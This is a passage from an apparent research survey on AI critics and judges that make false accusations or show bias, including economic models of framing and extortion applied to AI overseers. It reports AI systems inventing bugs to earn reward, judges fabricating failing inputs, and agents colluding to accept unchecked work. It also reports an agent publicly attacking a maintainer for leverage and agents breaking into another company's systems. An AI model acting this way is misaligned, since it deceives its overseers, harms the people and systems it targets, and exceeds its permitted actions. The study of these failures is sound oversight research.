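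The model that wrote these critiques could see the correct answer, which may have made matters worse. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a verifier with access to the answer finds reasons to fit the outcome, marking sound steps as wrong when the solution ends in a wrong answer and passing flawed steps when it ends in a right one. The researchers also ran 16 checks without the answer and took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own blind labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But the practical benefit was modest. On a benchmark for locating the first error in a solution, a verifier trained on these votes scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for one trained on checks that used the answer.

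### Training on mostly faulty work

A critic can also learn to reject everything. In one experiment by Yang, Guo and colleagues, about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and a verifier received a reward of 1 for a correct true-or-false verdict and 0 otherwise. The verifier quickly moved towards answering "false" every time.

The arithmetic explains why. If a share w of the training cases is faulty, constant rejection earns an average of w. A verifier that actually tries to tell the cases apart, with miss rate m and false accusation rate f, earns

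w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − f)

When w is 75%, a verifier that misses 20% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejects 40% of correct ones earns 0.75, the same as it would earn by rejecting everything. If either rate were higher, the verifier would earn more by rejecting everything. Verifiers are weakest early in training, so the incentive to do this is strongest then.

Yang, Guo and colleagues solved the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A verifier that rejects every solution then earns a reward of only 0.5, while the verifier in the example earns 0.7. With balanced data, their verifier's rewards and accuracy rose together.

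Balancing prevents the collapse, but it may still leave a critic too ready to accuse. In a balanced training set, a critic maximises its reward by rejecting any case in which the evidence favours a fault even slightly. If only 1% of the cases it sees in deployment are faulty, the evidence would have to favour a fault by 99 to 1 before rejection became the better choice. A critic that kept its training threshold there would make many false accusations. This matters more when a critic monitors agents that seldom misbehave than when it checks answers to hard maths problems, where wrong solutions are common.

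The problem can get worse when the training set contains no correct work. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repair code. Every training program contained a bug, and the standard reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests, so a model could never earn a reward by leaving a program unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. They compared the standard training with their own method, PreciseCoder, which bases two thirds of the reward on passing the tests and one third on the quality of the edits. Edit quality combines the share of bugs repaired with the share of edited lines that the repair needed. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model left untouched.

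| Model | Before training | After standard training | After PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 27% | 46% |

Standard training made all three models more likely to change correct code, whereas PreciseCoder made them much less likely to do so, even though it never showed them a correct program. They repaired faulty programs about as well as they did with standard training. Apparently a model that learns to justify each line it edits also gets better at recognising when no edit is needed.

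These models were repairing code, so an edit is only indirect evidence that a model classified the program as faulty. The request to fix a program also implied that something was wrong with it. Standard training reduced the share of correct programs that the models broke, from 19% to 18% for the smallest model and from 19% to 11% for the middle one, so many of the extra edits were harmless. Still, even the best results are poor for an overseer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model that Zhan and colleagues tested without extra training, left only 48% of the correct programs unchanged.

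### Rewards for faults that a grader accepts

A developer might try to avoid these problems by having someone read each critique and reward the critic for faults that seem real. This also rewards the critic for any invented fault the grader believes. Suppose graders accept 30% of invented bugs, and the critic gets one point for each accepted bug and loses nothing for a rejected one. Ten invented bugs will score as much, on average, as three real ones, and may be far easier to produce.

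OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early example of a critic trained on human judgments of its critiques, reviewed code written by AI models. According to the summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), people preferred critiques of this kind to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, and the critic found mistakes in training data that reviewers had previously rated flawless. It also hallucinated bugs. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, so they were filtering some out.

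CriticGPT's developers faced a trade-off between finding more real bugs and inventing fewer false ones, which *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* calls "the precision cost of a louder critic". The example with ten inventions exaggerates the incentive to invent faults, since raters who compare whole critiques can mark one down for an obvious falsehood. But they can only penalise inventions they notice, so this kind of training will tend to remove the most obvious ones first.

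Later work, including DeepSeek's meta-verifier and *ExecuCritic* (2026), has tried to replace the grader's impression with something more reliable. *ExecuCritic* bases a code critic's reward on the results of running the program. Its developers saw no sign of the critic gaming the reward, which they attribute to this use of test results. The critic's help reduced all seven types of error they examined, and errors involving imports and programming interfaces fell by 34%. The method needs a working test for every training problem, so it doesn't extend easily to work such as documentation.

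However, running the code is not enough. Zhan and colleagues' standard training also used test results, and models still learned to edit correct programs. The tests checked whether the final program worked, but not whether any particular complaint about the original was true. To discourage critics from inventing faults, the test has to check the specific fault they named.

Instructions can create a similar pressure without any training. *CR-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI code reviewers, includes a prompt for a second round of review that says the previous review probably missed important bugs and tells the reviewer to "Prioritize ADDING missed bugs over removing uncertain ones". This may be sensible when missed bugs are the main concern, but a reviewer that found every bug in the first round can add more only by inventing them.

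### Critics that miss more than they invent

There is good evidence that critics often make the opposite error and approve wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the same model wrote each answer and then, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Every critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it objected to right ones. Readers can calculate the critics' error rates and the precision of their objections from the published results.

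| Critic | Task | Right answers it objected to | Wrong answers it endorsed | Objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visual puzzles | 1% | 22% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Visual puzzles | 3% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% | 67% |

Adding a critic slightly reduced how often judges rejected correct answers in all five pairings of models, compared with debates in which only the answer's author spoke. In the three pairings where the critic helped, most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. These results are evidence against the worry that critics will flood judges with false charges.

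There are three reasons to be cautious about these reassuring results. First, the base rate of wrong answers in these experiments was high, between 26% and 40%, so the critics had plenty of real faults to find. If 1% of answers were wrong and Qwen3.5-122B kept the same error rates, only 13% of its objections would be correct.

The critics also had little reason to invent faults. The instructions for the code tasks described a collaborative review in which a critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about critics whose training or instructions reward them for every fault they report.

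False objections were much more common in code than in the visual puzzles. The researchers suggest this is because invented faults are easier to make plausible in code. A false rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with one of the worked examples, but a false account of how a program runs can convince a reader who doesn't run it. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, because different models did the two kinds of task.

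One such account concerned a program that solved a tournament problem correctly and passed all ten tests. Qwen3.5-122B worked through it by hand, skipped a line that reduced a counter at the end of each cycle, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The program's author pointed out the line it had skipped, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. In one of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and complained of an illegal colour. It too stood by its complaint after the author quoted the row again. Both critics began with a simple mistake, but in the second round they defended it despite having been given the means to check it.

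Judges sometimes invented faults that no critic had raised. In one case, a program's author and its critic agreed, correctly, that it worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program would corrupt the last item in a list by writing to position −1, even though the line just before the write ruled out that case. The judge supported its claim with two accounts of the program's output that contradicted each other.

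The judge's instructions may have encouraged this. The judge had to distrust the author's defence, work through the program independently, and reject a solution only if it had a concrete input on which the solution failed. The researchers examined correct solutions that judges had rejected after a debate and found that the judges had often made up the failing input. The demand for evidence was supposed to prevent baseless rejections, but nobody ran the input, so an invented one also met the requirement. In AutoMonitor-Bench, monitors that had to supply quotations often made more false accusations, perhaps for a similar reason.

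The researchers also tried a simpler prompt without the sceptical instructions. They measured accuracy with equal weight given to right and wrong answers. It rose from 0.66 to 0.75 for a Qwen3.5-35B judge that saw only the proposed answer, but fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for a gpt-oss-20B judge, partly because that judge more often returned verdicts in an unusable format. A sceptical prompt can therefore reduce one model's accuracy and improve another's, so it has to be tested on each model.

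The pattern of leniency has exceptions. The experiments tested five pairs of models in four formats, and in three of the twenty combinations judges rejected right answers more often than they endorsed wrong ones. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.5 judging puzzle answers with no arguments from either side. It wrongly rejected an answer in 21% of all cases and wrongly endorsed one in 16%. It could solve only 29% of these puzzles itself, and it sometimes derived a wrong rule and then rejected a correct answer for breaking it. An overseer weaker than the system it checks may often be in this position.

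### Judges that favour particular systems

Some biases make a judge treat one system worse than another. The most studied is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. A model that writes better answers deserves to rank them highly, so the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

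self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

On average, the models ranked their own responses 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight favoured themselves. The gap was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Naming the model that wrote each response slightly reduced the bias on the doctors' questions.

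This method removes differences in quality, but it can't separate favouritism from shared belief. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it as an author and approve of it as a judge. This also biases the ranking, and hiding the author's name won't prevent it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's choices. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own phrasing. Overall self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Together with Ansari and colleagues' result,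 this suggests that self-preference depends on something in the text, such as familiar wording or shared beliefs, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Chae and colleagues then told each judge that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". The label was false half the time. On a seven-point scale, sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and sets labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. Who had really chosen the elements made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, and on average the "another language model" label lowered scores below what the same judges had given with no label. This is a concern for oversight because overseers usually know that they are checking another system.

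The name of a specific model can also change a judge's score. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues with three commercial judges, in which attributing a blog post to Claude raised its score and attributing it to Gemini lowered it. This looks like an effect of reputation, since Claude and Gemini were among the judges and Gemini gave lower scores to posts attributed to itself.

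Style and length can also bias a verdict. Ansari and colleagues cite work on clinical answers in which long responses still scored highly even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues found the opposite with restaurant recommendations, where longer explanations made several overseers more suspicious. The effect of length may depend on the judge's task. A judge that scores general quality can take length as a sign of effort, while one that looks for a single failed requirement has more claims to doubt in a longer answer.

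### From a biased score to a false charge

A biased ranking differs from a false accusation of misconduct, which makes an untrue claim about what a system did. Some answer must come last in any ranking, even if all of them are excellent. When a judge moves its own answer up by 1.22 places among eight, the other seven move down by an average of 0.17 places each. A competitor may lose a contract as a result, even though the judge hasn't accused it of anything.

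Self-preference can produce unequal treatment even when every accusation is true. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes-or-no questions that a program could settle, such as whether a text avoided commas or code passed a test. They divided how often a judge passed its own failed outputs by how often it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For code, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. But GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it rarely passed anyone's failures, and a few errors can produce such a high ratio.

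A judge of this kind lets its own failures through but reports other systems' failures accurately. Its accusations are all correct, but a principal who counts them will conclude that the other systems fail more often than its own. DeepSeek's proof generator showed a related weakness before special training. When it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

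A biased score can lead to a false charge when the principal treats any score below a threshold as grounds for an accusation. Suppose a company automatically reports any output that scores below 4.7 on Chae and colleagues' scale. The same average set of story elements would pass if labeled "your own selection" but be reported if labeled "another language model". The bias matters most for cases near the threshold. If nearly all innocent cases score far above it, a shift of 0.4 points will produce few false charges.

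These studies measure scores, rankings and undeserved passes, so they don't show how often bias leads a judge to accuse a particular system falsely. A direct test would take logs of innocent behaviour, change only the name of the system, and count the accusations. It would also need logs of real misconduct, because a judge that accuses one system more often might be more alert to it and also catch more of its real offences.

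Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Voting works less well against a bias that all the judges share. Chae and colleagues found such a bias when they tested ten judges, all of which scored work lower when the label attributed it to another model. Removing the label takes almost no effort and addresses that bias directly, as long as the log doesn't reveal which system produced it.

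## When the overseer gains by accusing: economic models of framing and extortion

A critic can learn to invent faults without trying to get anything from the system it accuses. Police officers, tax inspectors and auditors sometimes accuse people they know to be innocent because they gain from the accusation. Economists have worked out when such accusations benefit the accuser. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, were by their own account the first to analyse bribery, extortion and framing together with the rewards and penalties a state can use against them.

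The model has four parties. An offender commits a harmful act for private gain, and an innocent person does not. An enforcer, such as a police officer, catches some offenders and also meets innocent people in situations where the state would believe a false report about them. The state sets the fines, pays for detection and acts on the enforcer's reports.

In bribery, an offender pays the enforcer not to report a real offence. In framing, the enforcer reports an innocent person. In extortion, the enforcer demands money from an innocent person in return for not framing them. Taking money from a guilty person counts as bribery here, even if the enforcer asked for it.

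### How corruption weakens deterrence

Suppose first that the state does nothing about corruption. Let f now be the fine for the offence, rather than a false accusation rate. An offender will pay up to f to avoid a report, and an enforcer who earns nothing by reporting will accept any bribe above zero. They settle on a bribe of λf, where λ is the enforcer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. An innocent person who believes an enforcer's threat to report them falsely expects the same fine, so they pay the same bribe.

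Let p be the probability that the enforcer catches an offender, and θp the smaller probability that the enforcer is in a position to frame an innocent person. Someone who would gain g from the harmful act can expect g − pλf after committing it and −θpλf after staying innocent. They will commit it if g is greater than

ĝ = (1 − θ)pλf

The threshold ĝ measures deterrence, since only people who would gain more than ĝ find the act worthwhile. Without corruption, ĝ would equal pf. Bribery multiplies it by λ, because offenders pay a bribe instead of the full fine. Extortion multiplies it by 1 − θ, because innocent people may now have to pay too. Polinsky and Shavell call this effect the dilution of deterrence.

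In their example, the act does $1,500 of harm and people's gains from it are spread evenly between zero and $2,000. Ideally, only people who gain more than $1,500 would commit it. The fine is $10,000, which is everything an offender owns, and catching a share p of offenders costs $10,000 × p². If nobody is corrupt, the state does best by catching only 11% of offenders, because detection is so expensive. This deters everyone who would gain less than $1,100.

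When λ is 0.7 and θ is 0.3, bribery alone lowers deterrence to $770. Innocent people also have a 3.3% chance of paying $7,000 in extortion, an expected loss of $231, which lowers deterrence further to $539. The share of people who commit the act rises from 45% to 73%. Social welfare, which is the offenders' gains minus the harm they do and the cost of detection, falls from −$98 to −$289 per person.

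This sum excludes fines, bribes and extortion payments because they only move money from one person to another. It therefore leaves out the victim's $7,000 loss, and the whole decline comes from additional harmful acts. By the same reasoning, a principal should want to prevent false accusations against AI systems even if it gives no weight to the systems' interests.

Honest mistakes also weaken deterrence, as economists had shown before Polinsky and Shavell. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Gemini-2.5-Flash caught more misconduct when it had to quote evidence, but it also accused many more innocent responses. Misbehaving raised the chance of an accusation by 49 percentage points without the quotations and by 35 with them. If every accusation led to the same penalty, requiring quotations would therefore reduce deterrence, even though it helped the model catch more misconduct.

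### When framing pays

The extortion in the example depends on Polinsky and Shavell's fragile assumption that an indifferent enforcer will carry out the threat to frame someone. Such an enforcer earns nothing for reports and risks nothing for false ones, so has no reason either to frame people or to refrain. If indifferent enforcers did not carry out the threat, deterrence would stay at $770. Later in the paper, Polinsky and Shavell reverse this assumption and give the enforcer a motive, a reward r for each report.

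Suppose the state discovers a framing with probability q. It then takes back the reward and fines the enforcer F. A framing earns r with probability 1 − q and costs F with probability q, so the threat to frame is credible only if

(1 − q)r > qF, or equivalently r > qF / (1 − q)

To prevent framing, the fine has to be at least (1 − q)/q times the reward, where q is the share of framings the state discovers. If the state discovers 10% of framings, the fine has to be at least nine times the reward.

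| Chance of discovering a framing | Smallest fine that prevents framing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the reward |
| 25% | 3 × |
| 10% | 9 × |
| 5% | 19 × |
| 1% | 99 × |

The probability q is the chance of exposing a given false report, which is lower than the share of reports that somebody checks. If an auditor examines a fifth of all accusations and recognises half of the false ones among them, q is only 10%. The victim's punishment does not appear in the condition, though it limits how much the enforcer can extort.

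### Why rewards against bribery encourage framing

An enforcer who takes a bribe gives up the reward for reporting, so the bribe has to be worth at least r. The offender will pay no more than f. Raising the reward therefore leaves less room for a bargain, and penalties for bribery leave less still. Bribery stops once the reward reaches

f − q_B × (the offender's fine for bribery + the enforcer's fine for bribery)

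where q_B is the chance that the state discovers a bribe. This threshold is usually far above the reward at which framing starts to pay, so a reward large enough to stop bribery will also make framing profitable.

Polinsky and Shavell extend their example by assuming that each enforcer has $10,000 to lose and that the state can pay to investigate corruption. The state then does best by catching 12% of offenders, 10% of bribes and 6% of framings. With these figures, enforcers profit from framing when the reward exceeds $638, and bribery stops only when the reward reaches $8,000.

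The state chooses a reward of $638. Offenders still pay bribes, now $7,546 each, but nobody frames or extorts anyone. The level of deterrence recovers to $935 and welfare to −$175. The effect of choosing a different reward follows from the paper's formulas, if everything else stays the same:

| Reward per report | Corruption that occurs | Level of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bribery | $912 |
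| $638 | Bribery | $935 |
| Slightly more than $638 | Bribery and extortion | $698 |
| $8,000 | Extortion | $888 |
| $10,638 or more | Framing | $862 |

Up to $638, a higher reward makes bribes more expensive and so deters more offences. Just above $638, threats to frame become credible and innocent people start paying. Deterrence then rises again, because a higher reward increases both bribes and extortion payments, and enforcers catch offenders more often than they can trap the innocent. Above $8,000, there is no bribery left to discourage, so a higher reward only makes innocence more costly. The best reward is therefore always at one of the two thresholds.

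The better threshold depends on the parameter values. In a second version of the example, λ is 0.3, so bribes are small and bribery does more damage, and θ is only 0.1. The state pays a reward of $9,600, which ends bribery. Any reward above $204 makes framing profitable, so enforcers extort $9,386 from every innocent person they can trap. The state accepts this because it happens to only 1.1% of innocent people.

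Raising q raises the reward at which framing becomes profitable, and raising q_B lowers the reward needed to stop bribery. If detection were cheap enough, the state could make these two thresholds equal and eliminate every kind of corruption.

### Why punishing extortion can backfire

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should impose the largest possible fine for framing but should not punish extortion at all. In the second example, an innocent person who refuses to pay the enforcer loses $9,800 on average, because the state discovers 2% of framings and returns the fine in those cases. Paying the enforcer costs $9,386. The enforcer expects to make $9,208 by framing, so the bargain leaves the two of them $592 better off in total.

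Suppose the state now fines people for extortion. If the expected fines add up to less than $592, the bargain still goes ahead, but the innocent person bears part of the extra cost. If they add up to more, the enforcer gives up on extortion and frames the person, who then loses $9,800. Either way, the policy increases an innocent person's losses and weakens deterrence.

The argument assumes that the enforcer would carry out the threat to frame the victim, that framing takes no effort, and that victims can tell which threats are real. Polinsky and Shavell discuss what happens without the last two assumptions. If enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, punishing extortion makes that work less profitable, so they may do less of it.

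If victims cannot tell which threats are real, some enforcers will bluff. An enforcer who faces a high risk of discovery might never frame anyone but still collect money by pretending they would. Punishing extortion stops these bluffers, and they will not frame people instead. The punishment may be worthwhile if there are many bluffers, especially if the other enforcers already extort nearly as much as their victims would lose by being framed.

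Both exceptions seem common among human officers, which narrows the conclusion. The more robust lesson is that banning demands does not remove the profit from false accusations. If that profit remains, an enforcer who can no longer demand payment for staying silent may still make the accusation.

### Tolerating bribes and making evidence hard

Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo (1999), in *Corruption, extortion and evasion*, found that collecting a progressive tax without evasion or corruption may require paying inspectors a commission on reports of high income but not on reports of low income. The commission gives an inspector a reason to refuse a rich taxpayer's bribe. According to the later paper *Anticorruption reforms, tax evasion, and the role of harassment*, paying for it requires a higher average tax rate, so a fairer system is somewhat less efficient. Without such measures, corruption and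 evasion shift the tax burden towards people with lower incomes.

An inspector who earns a commission for reporting high incomes could also be tempted to exaggerate them. Hindriks and colleagues, like Polinsky and Shavell, rely on incorruptible outside investigators to punish such abuse. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) asked what a principal can do without such investigators.

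In one economic model, a worker who makes an effort may still produce poor results through bad luck. When results are poor, the principal sends a supervisor, who finds proof of effort, proof of shirking or nothing conclusive. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it alone, though she can forge proof of effort with the worker's help.

Suppose the worker receives $100 when the supervisor reports proof of effort and nothing otherwise. If the supervisor finds no proof, the worker will offer her part of the $100 to help forge it. The principal can prevent this by paying her $100 for reporting that she found nothing. But a supervisor who has proof can then earn $100 by hiding it, so she can demand money from a worker who did nothing wrong. Paying her for proof of effort as well would make forgery attractive again.

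Khalil and colleagues show that the principal does better by tolerating the bribe. If the supervisor finds nothing, she and the worker forge a report and share the $100, so the worker might keep $50. If she finds real proof of effort, the worker keeps the full $100. The bribe therefore partly penalizes the worker when proof is missing, which leaves him a reason to make an effort. Extortion weakens that reason by taking money from workers who did make an effort, so in this model it is never worth tolerating.

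That conflicts with Polinsky and Shavell's second example, in which the state tolerates extortion to end bribery. Khalil and colleagues attribute the difference to the outside investigators and to θ, since extortion does little damage if enforcers rarely have the chance to frame anyone. They also describe framing that needs no invented evidence. An overseer could frame a system this way by omitting the log entry that clears it, and every statement in the overseer's report would still be true.

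The conflict between preventing bribery and preventing extortion disappears if nobody can forge the evidence. In an earlier draft, *Allowing the lesser of two evils* (2006), Khalil and colleagues compare running a red light, where an officer's word may be enough to convict, with drunk driving, where a conviction requires a blood test. A reward for catching drunk drivers gives officers a reason to refuse bribes, and they cannot earn it by accusing a sober driver unless they can fake the test. The same reward for red-light offences encourages false reports.

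Khalil and colleagues therefore recommend making information hard to forge, for example by using cameras to catch speeding drivers. For AI overseers, records that the overseer cannot alter would serve the same purpose. Khalil and colleagues also suggest an honest appeals process, which works better against extortion than against bribery because the victim of extortion has a reason to complain. They warn, though, that officials often dismiss such complaints as malicious.

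Angelucci and Russo (2017), in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports*, propose a different solution for officials who issue permits. Before the official decides, a business can admit that it broke the rules. It then gets no permit, and the official gets a bonus. Otherwise the official receives the same pay whether or not the business gets its permit. An official therefore gains nothing by threatening an honest business, which can refuse to confess. A dishonest business cannot offer a bribe larger than the bonus, so it may as well confess. Nobody has to check the confessions, but the scheme works only if innocent parties refuse to confess, and a principal cannot assume that AI systems will refuse.

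### From enforcers to AI overseers

Most terms in Polinsky and Shavell's model have a counterpart in AI oversight.

| Law enforcement | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| State | Principal |
| Enforcer | Overseer |
| Offender | Overseen system that misbehaved |
| Innocent person | Overseen system that did nothing wrong |
| Fine for the offence | Retraining, restriction or shutdown of the overseen system |
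| Reward for a report | Training reward for an accusation, or continued use of an overseer that reports a lot |
| Fine for framing | Negative training reward, or retraining or removal of the overseer |
| Chance of discovering a framing | Chance that an audit exposes a false accusation |
| Bribe or extortion payment | A favour passed through a shared channel, such as a lenient review in return |

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends dedicated overseer agents because they "have no stake in the primary reward", the one that the monitored agents are pursuing. But under its proposal, developers also optimise these overseers to identify suspicious coordination, which gives the overseers a stake in finding some.

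The framing condition can help a developer set training rewards. Suppose a critic gets one point for an accusation that the grader accepts and loses one point for an accusation that the grader recognises as false. If the grader recognises only 10% of invented accusations, each invention earns 0.8 points on average. A penalty equal to the reward removes this gain only if the grader recognises at least half of them. In the earlier example of the critic that invented bugs, graders rejected 70% of the inventions, but the critic lost no points for them. A penalty of 0.43 points per rejection would have removed the average gain from inventing bugs.

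The developer can also reward correct clearances, which Polinsky and Shavell do not consider. If clearing an innocent system earns c points, framing pays only when

(1 − q)r − qF > c

If c is as large as r, an overseer never gains by framing a system, even when nobody discovers false accusations. DeepSeek's reward for scoring proofs correctly has this property when the verifier knows that a proof is sound. In practice, though, the principal seldom knows which clearances are correct. If it rewards every clearance as much as an accusation, an overseer loses nothing by clearing a guilty system, so even a tiny bribe could persuade it to do so.

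Continued use of an overseer can either discourage or encourage framing. Polinsky and Shavell suggest paying enforcers high wages so that they have more to lose if the state catches and dismisses them. An overseer that keeps its position regardless of how many accusations it makes also has something to lose if caught, provided that the prospect of removal affects its behaviour. But if the principal tries several overseers and keeps the one that reports the most, continued use becomes a reward for accusing. This selects for overseers that accuse readily, even if the prospect of removal doesn't affect how any of them behaves.

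Competition can give an overseer a motive to accuse falsely even when accusations earn no reward. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), AI agents whose rewards depended on their standing relative to a peer interfered with the peer's work when a permitted action let them do so. In one setting, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that was locked out of a slot it needed at that moment. These agents were not overseers, but a judge model that competes with the systems it ranks could have a similar reason to mark them down.

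### Bribes and threats between AI systems

AI systems can behave as though they had exchanged bribes even when no payment was made. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that, in each of ten rounds, completed a task and then checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the rules always required rejection.

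The work was correct 87% of the time, and after each round the agents learned whether their verdicts had matched its quality. An agent that followed the rules was therefore repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. Agents built on Qwen3.6-27B gradually stopped asking for the log, and both partners accepted each other's work in 65% of rounds. Neither had to offer the other anything, because the feedback rewarded both for approving.

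Luo and colleagues reduced this to 1% with a training reward that depended on whether the agents had the log. Without it, agents lost one point for accepting work and none for rejecting it, whether or not the work was correct. With it, they gained a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. When the log was available, the trained agents still accepted work as often as before.

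In these experiments, a rejection meant that the agent could not verify the work. A principal that treated every rejection as an accusation would punish work that was correct 87% of the time.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, provide some evidence on how AI systems use the power to punish. Groups of five AI players contributed tokens to a shared pool. Every five rounds, the players elected a manager, who saw each player's contribution and could punish or reward individuals. Two of the six models tested offered private deals when the manager had no salary, and five did when the manager had a salary of five tokens a round.

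Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent private messages that warned of punishment, 13 times across all the experiments and always while campaigning to be manager. Seyedin and colleagues do not report any manager accusing a player of something it had not done. The game gave managers little reason to make false accusations, because every token they spent on punishment came out of their own earnings. The results are averages from a few runs per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

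The parties also honoured only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Polinsky and Shavell assume that an enforcer who takes the money keeps quiet, but acknowledge that victims might refuse to pay if the enforcer could demand more later. AI overseers that break most of their promises would make poor extortionists, at least against systems that remember earlier dealings.

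### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a police officer, a deployed overseer usually receives no reward after making a report, because its training is over. Past rewards affect it only through the habits it learned in training, and announcing a new penalty may not change those habits unless the developer retrains it. The announcement might affect overseers that reason about consequences, as the Claude judges did when they returned false labels to protect other models' refusals.

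Polinsky and Shavell also assume that enforcers know who is innocent. An AI overseer may accuse a system falsely by mistake, so a penalty meant for framing will also punish honest errors, and a large penalty may teach an uncertain overseer not to report what it suspects.

In the economic model, the enforcer's wealth limits the fine. In training, the developer can set a penalty of any size, including a fine of 99 times the reward. But rare, very large penalties make training erratic, an objection Luo and colleagues raise to punishing agents heavily for accepting bad work. In their setting, the penalty would have to be about 11 times the basic reward and grow as the partner became more reliable.

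Extortion and bribery also require some way for the overseen system to respond. A reviewer that exchanges comments with a coding agent over many rounds can make demands, but a monitor that reads a finished log and writes to the principal cannot. Removing the channel between overseer and system prevents both extortion and bribery, but not framing, which requires only an overseer and a principal who believes it. For the same reason, punishing an overseer for making demands could backfire if it still gains from accusations. The exception for enforcers who have to work to frame people is less reassuring here, because an AI model can write a false accusation with almost no effort.

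The effect on deterrence depends on what follows an accusation. If accusations feed into the overseen system's training, false ones reduce the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour, much as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula. If an accusation only stops the current run, the system may learn nothing from it, and the loss is the work the run would have completed.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the people who detect corruption are not corrupt themselves, which may be the hardest part of their model to reproduce. A principal that checks one AI overseer with another cannot assume this, since the two may share biases or incentives. Planted cases, which resemble a contract proposed by the economist David Rahman, avoid some of this difficulty because the principal already knows the correct verdict.

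### The search for a real case

A limited search of research papers and the web in December 2026 found no documented case of an AI overseer framing or extorting a system it oversaw. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because anyone who finds a false accusation must still show that the overseer knew it was false. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also notes that public material about an incident often contains too little information to interpret the incident easily.

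Researchers have anticipated the problem. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent compares a traditional statistical algorithm with an AI system that performs worse. The test checks whether the agent secretly rewrites the results, erases the traces and recommends the AI system. The framework presents this as behaviour to watch for and does not report that any agent did it.

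In the closest real incident, which Anthropic describes, an autonomous coding agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This resembles extortion in that the agent used damage to his reputation as leverage. But the agent was the one under review, it had no authority over the maintainer, and no principal was relying on its reports.

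Other cases involve agents of equal standing. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies in which researchers probed AI agents for weaknesses, reports "agent-to-agent libelous sharing". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines conflicts between agents that share an environment. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on that research, three Claude agents received incompatible instructions for the same software project without knowing about each other. Each noticed changes that interfered with its work, assumed the interference was deliberate and escalated, in some cases by disabling the others' accounts. The agents had misjudged each other's intentions, so this was closer to a mistaken accusation than to framing.

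In a much more serious incident in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation set up a shared message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any of the agents tried to stop the others or report them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, so reporting on each other was presumably not part of their task.

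## What false accusations do to the system that is accused

A false accusation does its most lasting damage when a developer uses the overseer's verdict as a training reward, because training then changes the accused system. The amount of damage depends on how often the overseer errs, and even more on whether its errors follow a pattern.

### How errors shrink the reward for good conduct

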